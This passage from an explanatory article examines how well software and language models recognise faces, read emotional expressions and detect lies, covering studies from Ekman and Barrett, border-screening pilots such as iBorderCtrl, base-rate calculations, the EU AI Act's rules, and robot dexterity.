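
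### Recognizing a person

Honda's *Introducing a New ASIMO Featuring Intelligence Technology* announced in 2002 that the robot could recognize up to ten faces, the same limit Big Think mentioned in 2010. According to Honda, Asimo could recognize these people while they or the robot were moving, call them by name and guide them. In 2011, Honda said that Asimo could recognize a face and a voice at the same time, and could follow several people speaking at once.

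Current systems have no such limit, because they do not need retraining for each new person. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, turns a picture of a face into 128 numbers. In training, the network sees two pictures of one person and a third of someone else, and the computer adjusts its parameters until:

distance between the two pictures of the same person + a safety margin < distance between pictures of different people

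"Distance" here means how far apart the two lists of numbers are. To register Maria, a robot stores the 128 numbers from one good picture, and when someone comes to the door, it looks for the closest list in its memory. At one byte per number, the lists for a million people would take up 128 megabytes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2018 that the best programs could search good portraits of 12 million people and miss the right person less than 0.2% of the time.

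FaceNet needs about 1.6 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 0.01% of what the Jetson Thor robot computer can do with eight-bit numbers. Designing FaceNet also did not require knowing how the brain recognizes faces. Freedman's examples of a friend seen from behind or with something in front of the face remain harder to recognize, mostly because the camera captures less of the face.

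### Naming an expression

Much expression-recognition software builds on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. In the late 1960s, he and Wallace Friesen visited the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had had little contact with outsiders. The two researchers told short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked listeners to pick the matching face from a few photographs. Most chose the face that Americans would have chosen, but they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Ekman concluded that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise are basic emotions, and that each has a facial expression that humans inherited through evolution.

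In 1978, Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible facial movement. For example, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 6 raises the cheeks. The system describes only the movements, not what they mean. Early software measured these movements, or simpler features such as edges and textures, and matched them to the pattern expected for each emotion. An ordinary laptop can do this in real time.

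Neural networks later learned the patterns from photographs that people had labeled "happy", "angry" and so on. Such a network gives a probability for each of seven or eight labels. It typically takes 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ operations per picture, so a robot could check ten faces a second with a tiny fraction of its computing power. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* that the networks cannot explain their answers and that engineers often have to train a separate one for each collection of photographs.

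The newest approach uses multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images and sometimes sound. *Understanding Naturalistic Facial Expressions with Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models* points out that these models are not restricted to a short list of emotions. They can suggest awe or shame, or describe a face as part anger and part disgust, whereas older networks mostly learned the one label that a majority of people had chosen. Multimodal models can also use the rest of the scene and what the person is saying.

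This flexibility takes more computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained the model UniFER-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before it names an expression. With eight-bit parameters, Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth would limit the model to about 39 tokens a second, so a 400-token explanation would take about ten seconds. Most facial expressions last less than four seconds. If the model gives only the label, about eight tokens, it can answer in a fraction of a second, so slow hardware limits the explanations more than the recognition.

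### Comparing models with people

Models do well on photographs of actors who were told which emotion to show. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* describes a test with 672 such pictures of 43 actors. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* gives the scores as 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 84% for Google's Gemini 2.0 and 74% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Gemini matched people overall. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with the actor's sex or race. Like the Fore, the models mistook fear for surprise, in 36% to 52% of cases.

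GPT-4o did even better on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a harder-looking test in which people see only the area around someone's eyes and choose one of four words for that person's state of mind. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared 100 runs of GPT-4o with existing results from thousands of people. On the original 36 photographs, GPT-4o averaged 90% and 17,680 people averaged 71%. Only about one person in 20 did as well as the model. On a newer version with 37 photographs of people of different races, GPT-4o averaged 83% and 9,295 people averaged 62%. The original test has been in use since 2001, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training, but this is less likely to explain its lead on the newer version.

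Akben and colleagues also had groups vote on the answers to the original test. Groups of people chose the right word 99.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for groups of GPT-4o runs. Voting helps people because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The human score is also high because Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues, who made the test, kept a photograph only if at least half of a trial group picked the intended word. A large group will therefore almost always choose that word. The photographs came from magazines, and nobody knows whether the intended words describe what the people in them were feeling.

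Scores fall when the pictures are less tidy. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs from four standard collections, many of them found online or taken from films. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest among the general models, at 61.55%, and UniFER-7B reached 68.84%. Random guessing would score about 13%. Most models recognized more than 80% of happy faces but almost no contemptuous ones. GPT-4o scored only 23%, mainly because it called blurry faces "neutral". It did so well elsewhere that the low score is probably due more to trouble with tiny, unclear pictures than to poor knowledge of expressions. A robot's own camera could usually take clearer pictures.

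Expressions are also difficult for machines to read when faces move and speak. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* compares systems on four collections of acted expressions. They averaged about 74% on two fairly easy ones, but 44% on RAVDESS and 36% on CREMA-D, in which actors speak or sing. This may be partly because talking also moves the mouth. The makers of CREMA-D found that people could identify the intended emotion in 58% of its clips without sound, so people appear to be well ahead of the systems on that collection. The general-purpose models strongly favored "happy" and often missed fear, disgust and anger almost completely.

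*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* reports a similar bias from a test in which people and three Gemini models identified emotions expressed through gestures. The best model beat people on positive emotions, but all three did far worse on negative ones. This is a problem for a robot, which needs to notice when someone is frightened more than when someone is pleased.

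| What people and models judged | People | Models or software |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, original test | 71% | 90% |
| Eyes, multiracial test | 62% | 83% |
| Silent clips of actors speaking (CREMA-D) | 58% | 36% on average |
| Gestures, positive emotions | 76% | 64–85% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 77% | 51–59% |
| Spontaneous expressions | 15–65% | 50–70% |

The last row comes from *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*. Spontaneous expressions are those people make without instructions, for example while watching a film or smelling something unpleasant. The ranges show that people are often poor at this task, which makes "human-level" a lower standard than *Ex Machina* suggests. They do not show that software is better than people, because they combine studies with different recordings.

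Nearly all the general models in these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but it is less clear how much better any person or model can do from a face alone.

### How often faces show what people feel

In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than 1,000 studies. The five began with different views on whether faces reveal emotions. They asked how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and how rarely they make it when they feel something else.

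Barrett and her colleagues found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or when they have a stomachache. The researchers concluded that a scowl is not enough to identify anger, because it is only one of many things an angry person might do. They still considered faces meaningful, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict.

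A made-up example shows what this means for a robot. Suppose that someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 30% of that time, and scowls during 5% of the rest. The chance that this person is angry when scowling is:

(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%

A robot that detected scowls perfectly and interpreted each one as anger would be wrong three times out of four and would miss 70% of cases of anger, and a faster processor would not lower either error rate.

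Later research supports this. The review of spontaneous expressions cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who found that more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not fit the expected pattern. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers judged the emotion differently when they could read the scenario as well as see the face.

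Culture also affects how people read faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. This conflicts with Ekman's results from Papua New Guinea, and one likely reason is the method. Choosing from a few photographs after hearing a story is much easier than saying in one's own words what a face means, and the choices can suggest the answer.

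Groups within one country may also differ, though by less. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* describes an experiment by Kang and Lau with White American and Asian American participants. They read emotions better on their own group's faces than on the other group's when the expressions were spontaneous, but not when they were posed. The comparison was uneven, with 48 posed expressions and only 14 spontaneous ones, but it suggests that a system that reads all groups equally well in posed photographs might not do so with spontaneous expressions in a home.

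### What a label means

Observers labeled most of the training photographs, so a network trained on them learns to predict how observers would label a face. This can help a robot anticipate how guests may react to an owner who looks angry. But the prediction does not show whether the owner is angry, because nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt.

Observers often disagree about which emotion a face shows. AffectNet is one of the four collections that Zhang's team used. Ali Mollahosseini and colleagues, who built it, had two people label each of 36,000 pictures, and the two agreed on only about 61% of them. The best general model in Zhang's test scored 51% on AffectNet. A score of 90% would be hard to interpret, since a second person would not reach it.

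More photographs of the same kind would not solve this. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan's recordings from the world's phones would have given him an enormous number of faces but no direct record of what the people felt. Researchers can ask people how they feel while recording them, but this is slow, and people sometimes misjudge or misreport their feelings.

### The reply from defenders of basic emotions

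Ekman argued that people don't always show what they feel, because each culture has display rules about when to show, hide or exaggerate an emotion. In an experiment by Friesen, American and Japanese students made similar faces while watching unpleasant films alone, but the Japanese students smiled more when an experimenter was in the room. If people often suppress their expressions, Ekman's theory predicts a low match between faces and feelings. Weak emotions may also produce weak expressions, and researchers cannot ethically terrify people in a laboratory.

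Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others also argue that critics have tested too narrow a version of the theory. They think that people express more than 20 emotions with the face, voice, gaze and body together, so most of this expression is lost when a study uses still photographs and six labels. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues reported using a neural network to study 6 million online videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. One weakness is that the network had learned to classify expressions from people's judgments of faces.

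*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* deals with this problem better, because the participants reported their own feelings. The researchers collected 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to short clips. They found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the feelings people reported. This is good evidence that faces contain more information than the six traditional patterns do.

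Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe an alternative called appraisal theory, which holds that parts of an expression come from a person's judgments about the situation. Someone might raise their eyebrows because an event is unexpected, then tighten their lips because it blocks a goal. Observers work out these judgments, then infer the emotion. If this is right, software should follow a face over time instead of matching one picture to a template.

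The disagreement matters less for a robot than for psychology. Cowen's results show patterns across tens of thousands of recordings, but a face could still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. And if display rules explain why people's faces do not match their feelings, the robot still cannot see the expression its owner is suppressing.

This weakens both premises of the original argument. Faster computers could find subtler patterns, but they could not recover information that never reached the face. Better brain science could not recover it either, unless the robot could scan its owner's brain. Humans find each other's faces just as hard to read, so a robot could match them without overcoming this limit.

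### Using the situation

People usually interpret a face using what they know about the person, for example that she has just lost her job, dislikes surprises or always looks stern when she reads. A robot can use such information too, and much of it is easier to put into words than a facial expression.

Models can already estimate feelings from a situation to some extent. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) tested how well Gemini could estimate viewers' feelings when given the clips but not the viewers' faces. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.55 with the feelings people reported, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a moderate result, and it applies to typical viewers, not a particular person.

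Language models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original studies averaged 56%.

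In two of the tests, the test-taker picks what a person in a story probably feels. In one story, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the possible answers are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The other tests are about how to handle an emotion, whether one's own or someone else's. In one question, a colleague starts crying because he has lost his job, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes.

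The models may have seen some of these questions before, because several of the tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests. Schlegel and colleagues gave the new and original versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult. Other people judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not very similar to any original. Memorized answers alone can't easily explain this, although the new tests were not better than the originals in every respect.

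A written test leaves out most of what makes a real encounter difficult, because someone has already noticed the important details and put them into words. In one story, a concertgoer feels like singing and dancing, laughs with her friends and notices her heart beating faster, and the reader only has to choose the best pair of emotions from a list. A robot at the concert would have to pick her out of the crowd, see which of her movements mattered and decide whether to react at all. One of the test batteries, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, has a part on recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use that part. A robot would also have to carry out its response, and listening well is harder than choosing the answer "take some time to listen to him".

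Still, the scores suggest that a lack of general knowledge about emotions is not the main obstacle. A robot that is unsure what someone feels could also ask, as people do. Asking "You look upset. Is something wrong?" may work better than using a more powerful face-reading program, provided that the robot does not ask every time someone frowns in concentration.

### Emo, a robot that smiles back

A robot in conversation has to read a face and react in time. If it smiles a second after a person does, its smile looks false. Yuhang Hu, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University addressed this with Emo, a robot head they described in *Human-Robot Facial Coexpression* (2024). It has soft silicone skin, cameras in its eyes and 26 motors that move its face and head.

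Emo uses two neural networks. One learned which motor commands produce which expression as the robot made random faces in front of a camera. The other learned from videos of people to detect the small movements that come before a full expression. In tests, it could predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiled, early enough for the robot to smile at the same moment.

This is an advance in timing, but the network can predict a movement without identifying its cause. Emo would presumably return a polite smile as readily as a happy one. People often do the same, so this may not matter much in a short conversation, but it would matter if the robot had to decide whether a patient who smiled and said "I'm fine" needed help.

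Emo is also only a head. A humanoid would have to do this while walking, carrying things and looking at several people, often from an angle that hides part of their faces. Neither predicting an expression nor making one seems to require a theory of how people produce smiles, or anything close to a brain's computing power.

### The European Union's ban at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems, including those in robots, from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

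The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and ways of moving. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, as well as simply detecting an obvious expression such as a smile. A humanoid in a European warehouse may therefore notice that a worker is smiling or about to fall asleep, but its owner may not use it to infer from the worker's face whether they are happy in the job. The ban does not apply in private homes, but where emotion recognition is not banned, the Act classes it as high-risk and generally requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it.

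The legislators' first reason is close to Barrett's argument. In the introductory text, they express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does not always express them the same way. They also criticize the systems for limited reliability, a lack of specificity and results that may not carry over to other people and settings.

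The other reasons would apply even if the technology worked. The text calls such systems intrusive and warns that they could lead to discrimination. It adds that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, so an inference about someone's mood could lead to worse treatment of that person or of a whole group.

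## Machines that try to detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because people tend to believe what others tell them. Experienced judges did no better. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest of so many people would score by guessing.

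One reason is that liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) collected 1,338 measurements of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars gave less convincing accounts and seemed more tense, but many of the signs had little or no connection with lying. The signs were clearer when people badly wanted to be believed, especially if their image was at stake rather than just money. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses computer simulations to argue that even the modest connections may be exaggerated, because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

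Premise 1 requires a robot to notice lies as people do, and a robot that was right 54% of the time would match the average judge in these experiments. Ava in *Ex Machina* does far better than that, so she is a poor guide to what "human-level" means here. However, many of the judges watched short recordings of strangers, and people can do better if they know something about the situation or can ask good questions.

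### The iBorderCtrl border interview

iBorderCtrl, a research project that received €4.5 million from the European Union, was an attempt to use a machine lie detector on the public. Best Practice AI's *The EU to pilot automated border-control system to enhance security at borders* describes a nine-month pilot in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, due to end in August 2019. Travelers from outside the EU would upload a picture of their passport at home, then answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. According to AlgorithmWatch, the project's tools also included identity checks and social media analysis.

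The lie detector, Silent Talker, finds the head and eyes in each frame of the video and records small details, such as whether the left eye is half closed. It summarizes one second of video, or 30 frames, as 38 numbers. A neural network turns these into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive), and the program averages the scores over an answer:

score for an answer = sum of the scores for its usable seconds ÷ number of usable seconds

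The system classifies an answer as deceptive if its score is 0.05 or more, truthful if it is −0.05 or less, and unclassifiable if it is in between. No psychologist tells the network which movements matter. Its designers accepted that no single movement shows that someone is lying, but hoped that a combination of many would.

In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday things and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 learned a false identity, and an assistant put a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, in a perfume box in their suitcase. They then had to lie when the guard asked who they were and what was in the case.

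The network classified about 96% of the one-second samples correctly when it had trained on other seconds from the same people. This figure means little. The researchers gave every second of a volunteer's interview the same label, truthful or deceptive, so a network could score almost 100% by recognizing the volunteer.

When the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, its average accuracy fell to 74% for liars and 76% for truth-tellers. They tested only nine such pairs, and the results varied widely. The program was right 100% of the time about some liars but 10% about another. It was right more than half the time in six of the nine tests on truth-tellers and seven of the nine on liars, which suggests it did better than guessing, but nine pairs are too few to show by how much. The researchers had also set the cut-off scores by hand using data from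 the same experiment, which tends to overstate a program's accuracy.

O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was too small and uneven. For instance, 7 of the 10 women were liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so the network could have become slightly more accurate by treating women as suspicious. The volunteers were also acting. Real smugglers have more to lose, but so do honest travelers afraid of missing a flight.

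The Intercept (2019) reported that Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, worried that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. The Intercept's reporters also tried the system and immediately got a false positive, according to the title of Statewatch's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*. One false positive is weak evidence of how often they happen, but a larger test would have to come from the project itself, and its documents were hard to get.

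Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist, asked for them. In January 2019, the EU agency that managed the grant released some in part and withheld the rest. Breyer, who became a member of the European Parliament later that year, sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor. By his account, the ruling opened to the public general discussions of whether such technology is reliable, ethical and legal. Information about how often this system wrongly accused people and whether it discriminated stayed secret to protect the companies' commercial interests.

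The EU's Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on September 7, 2023, but rejected part of the lower court's reasoning, according to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary. The participants' duty to respect fundamental rights did not prove that they had done so, so it could not justify keeping the documents secret.

### When nearly everyone is honest

Even a better detector would have trouble at a border, because most travelers have nothing to hide. Suppose that 1% of travelers lie, and that a machine is right 80% of the time about liars and 80% of the time about truth-tellers. Among 10,000 travelers:

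liars flagged = 100 × 0.80 = 80

honest travelers flagged = 9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980

share of flagged travelers who are lying = 80 ÷ (80 + 1,980) ≈ 4%

The machine would wrongly flag nearly 2,000 people as liars and miss 20 actual liars. A guard who let everyone through would judge 99% of them correctly.

The result could still be useful for deciding whom to question further, since a flagged traveler is about four times as likely to be lying as the average one, but it would be a very bad reason to turn someone away. For half of the flagged travelers to be liars, the machine would have to be right about more than 99% of honest people, which nobody claims. Verdict reports that Discern Science International, the company behind a similar system called AVATAR, claims an accuracy of 70% to 92%. If AVATAR were right about 92% of both liars and honest people, about one in ten flagged travelers would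 be lying.

False accusations are less of a problem where lies are common. If a child lies half the time about having brushed his teeth, a detector that is right 80% of the time will be right in 80% of its accusations. A mediocre lie detector might therefore be more useful to a household robot than to a border guard.

### The polygraph and the European rules

The polygraph, which dates from 1921, records a person's pulse, blood pressure and breathing during questioning. An examiner compares the reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other questions. The signals show arousal, but an innocent person may be frightened too. A test takes at least an hour and a half. O'Shea and colleagues cite a 1985 review in which only 10 of 250 studies were rigorous enough to include.

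In a larger review in 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate liars from truth-tellers at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, at least among people who have not learned how to beat them. It was much more critical of using the test to screen employees. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 innocent people but let eight spies through. Polygraph screening, which uses sensors attached to the body and a trained examiner, therefore has the same problem as screening at the border.

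The EU's AI Act does not ban such devices, but it classes AI systems that police, border, migration or asylum authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to manage the risks, train on suitable and representative data, and document and test the system's accuracy. They would find it very hard to defend data from 32 volunteers as representative of the people who cross Europe's borders. Authorities will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and assign a trained person to oversee it.

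Human oversight may help less than expected. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people who could overrule a program that judged written statements made its results worse when it was accurate. The researchers suggested that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone. However, the task was hypothetical, and the participants gained nothing by being right.

The Act's high-risk category for lie detectors covers their use by public authorities. Silent Talker's makers also planned to lease it to banks, law firms and insurance companies, according to the Policing Project. Those uses might instead fall under the Act's rules on emotion recognition, which also cover recognizing intentions.

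### Lies in writing

Machines detect lies in text more accurately than most people detect them in recordings. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or false. Across 3,653 models, the average accuracy was 74.4%, after adjusting for unequal numbers of truths and lies.

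That is well above 54%, but about a quarter of the reviewed reports used the same well-known family of hotel-review datasets. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on another website wrote the fake ones, so a program can learn to tell the two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying.

Many researchers also didn't know for certain who was lying. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that someone could fully check, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In others, the researchers inferred who had lied, sometimes by asking people to judge. A program trained on those judgments learns to copy the judges, as with labeled photographs of faces, and the judges may be hardly better than chance at spotting lies.

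Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had trained on. In some studies it fell to chance, for example when a model trained on false opinions judged false statements about people's plans. This makes sense if different kinds of lies leave different traces. Someone inventing a hotel stay may write few concrete details, while someone hiding one fact in a true story can supply plenty. Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, likewise point out that verbal signs of deception depend on the subject, the culture and the type of lie.

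The models also performed poorly when one kind of statement was rare. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always choosing the more common kind.

### Lies on video

A robot would also see the speaker. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs trained on courtroom recordings, laboratory experiments and Jimmy Fallon's television game *Box of Lies*, and then had to judge unfamiliar material. Eighteen teams submitted results. In the final phase, the winner was right 71.35% of the time, and the next two teams scored about 57%.

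Even the 57% figure overstates how well those two teams did. The organizers also calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most examples of a category without many false alarms. The two teams scored 8 and 11 out of 100. This suggests that their programs gave the same answer for nearly every clip, and that this answer was right for a little over half of them.

The winning team used ordinary software to measure facial movements, such as blinking and pulling up the corners of the lips, and translated the measurements into sentences. A language model then read the sentences and estimated, among other things, how hard the speaker was thinking. The result is promising, but it is only one result, and 71% is within the range that older methods reach on text.

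Researchers have little video for training lie detectors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, assembled what they call the largest collection from outside the laboratory, and it has only 1,695 clips. The clips average less than four seconds and come from versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth* in four countries, in which one contestant has a certain job and two others pretend to. Huang and colleagues warn that models trained on such small collections learn shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to separate liars from truth-tellers in those recordings.

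Some newer systems also explain their verdicts. In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and Yue (2026) trained a multimodal model to reason step by step about mismatches between the signals a speaker gives. An explanation that described the real evidence would help an investigator check the verdict. But Huang and colleagues note that such models can make up their reasons, and an invented reason might make a wrong accusation more convincing.

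### Language models as judges

Without special training, language models tend to favor one answer. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The experiments varied the situation, the length of the recording, the share of liars, the character the model was supposed to play, and whether it had video or only sound. They used more than 19,000 simulated judges in total, according to *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025).

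The model did best when people talked about their feelings toward friends, with an accuracy of 57.7%. It labeled 71.7% of those statements truthful. But when the recordings showed interrogations about cheating, it labeled more than three-quarters of the people as liars. In one experiment, it correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

With equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, those last two figures average 52.7%, which looks much like a human score. If only 5% of the people were lying, the same judge would be right just 23% of the time:

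0.05 × 85.8% + 0.95 × 19.5% ≈ 23%

Something like this happened in Markowitz and Levine's experiments. They used interviews that people had judged correctly more than 70% of the time. When the share of liars was realistic, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. This is the strongest evidence here that machines can fall short of people at detecting lies, and it also shows that 54% is not always the right standard.

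Other models have had the opposite bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, while language models judged 67% to 99% to be true. Together, the studies suggest that the models respond strongly to the kind of conversation and very little to the person speaking.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. But greater general ability may not be enough. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that newer models, including ones that reason before they answer, still had trouble judging whether statements were true.

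### Is there a reliable sign to find?

The machines may fail because they lack computing power or because we don't understand the brain well enough, which would fit the original argument. They may also fail because lying has no reliable outward sign.

Silent Talker's final network had fewer than 1,000 connections. Loconte and colleagues' comparison included language models with millions of times as many parameters, and these were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical methods. Medium-sized language models that researchers had trained specifically to detect lies did better, by 3.5 points. The comparison is limited because the researchers searched for studies in March 2025 and only 12 reports tested large language models, mostly without training them for the task. Still, if a shortage of computing power were the main problem, such a large increase should have made a bigger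 difference.

Very different methods also get similar scores. Loconte and colleagues compare the 74% for programs with about 70% for people who analyze statements with a detailed checklist, and 71% for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder. We would expect this if the statements themselves contain limited information about whether the speaker is lying.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, examined a similar question about people. Human judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze, or because there are hardly any good signs to look for. Hartwig and Bond concluded that the second reason explains most of the problem. People's intuitions about lying were more accurate than their reputation suggests, but liars and truth-tellers behaved too much alike for anyone to separate them well.

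But future methods may detect lies better than today's. Loconte and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor data, and think that a model trained on a large shared collection of lies in many languages might do better. They also estimate that a single verbal sign gives an accuracy of 55% to 60%, while a good combination of signs could in theory reach about 68%. DePaulo and colleagues would expect clearer signs in the lies that people care most about, which experimenters cannot easily reproduce.

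Lie detection also differs from face recognition because liars can adapt to the detector. A liar who learns that a machine looks for missing details can add some, so any reliable sign might stop working soon after it became widely known.

### Looking inside the brain

Brain scans provide the best case for the view that neuroscience is the obstacle. Even if a lie doesn't show on the face, it must differ from the truth somewhere in the liar's brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which increases in active areas. Lying often takes more effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to hold back one answer and make up another. That effort can show up as extra activity toward the front of the brain.

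Some early results were impressive. In 2005, the psychiatrist Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers "steal" either a ring or a watch and deny taking anything. The scans revealed which object they had taken in 28 of 31 cases. In a later experiment with a pretend act of sabotage, however, Kozel's team correctly identified all nine guilty participants but only five of the 15 innocent ones, and a test that wrongly flags most innocent people would be useless at a border.

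People can also beat the scanner. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported that their method was right about every participant until the participants learned to move their fingers and toes too slightly for an observer to notice. Accuracy then fell to 33%. The same brain areas are active during many kinds of difficult thinking, so the scan was probably detecting effort or attention rather than lying itself.

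Better brain science might solve this, which would support premise 3, but it would not help a robot much, because an fMRI scanner weighs several tons and the person inside has to lie still and cooperate. More importantly, people don't read each other's brains, so a robot can match them without doing so. A machine as good as Ava may require neuroscience, but it would be far above human level.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by watching faces. When Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a recent lie, most had heard the truth from someone else, found physical evidence or received a confession, usually well after the lie. Very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. A robot could use the same kinds of evidence, for example by checking whether the toothbrush is wet when a child says he has brushed his teeth.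 A good memory and a camera would help more with that than a model of the brain.

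## Robot hands and everyday chores

A robot that checks whether a toothbrush is wet also has to pick it up without knocking over the glass it stands in. The original argument leaves out this skill in handling objects, which may now be the harder part of building a human-level humanoid robot.

Hans Moravec, who estimated the retina's computing power, observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult or impossible (quoted in the blog post *Moravecs Paradox*). Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

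In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes AI models for robots, gives the usual explanation for why handling objects is harder for robots than for people. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day but rarely had to do mathematics, so evolution made people so good at handling things that they hardly notice the effort. They also can't explain how they do it. A great swimmer's written instructions are little use to someone who has never swum, and a programmer has the same trouble writing down how to hold a knife. Few people write such instructions anyway, so a robot has to learn physical skills from records of physical work, which are scarce.

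### Why a fast robot may fail at chores

Moravec's observation is partly out of date, because robots have become very good at moving around. In August 2026, a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, under Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The winner of the final the next day took 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The winner a year earlier took 21.50 seconds, according to New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025).

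Several finalists then crashed into a padded barrier. Some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that half of the 50 events copied human sports. The robots were less impressive in practical events. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) mentions that they had trouble hammering nails. The 2027 Games will emphasize cooking and ironing more, according to Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026).

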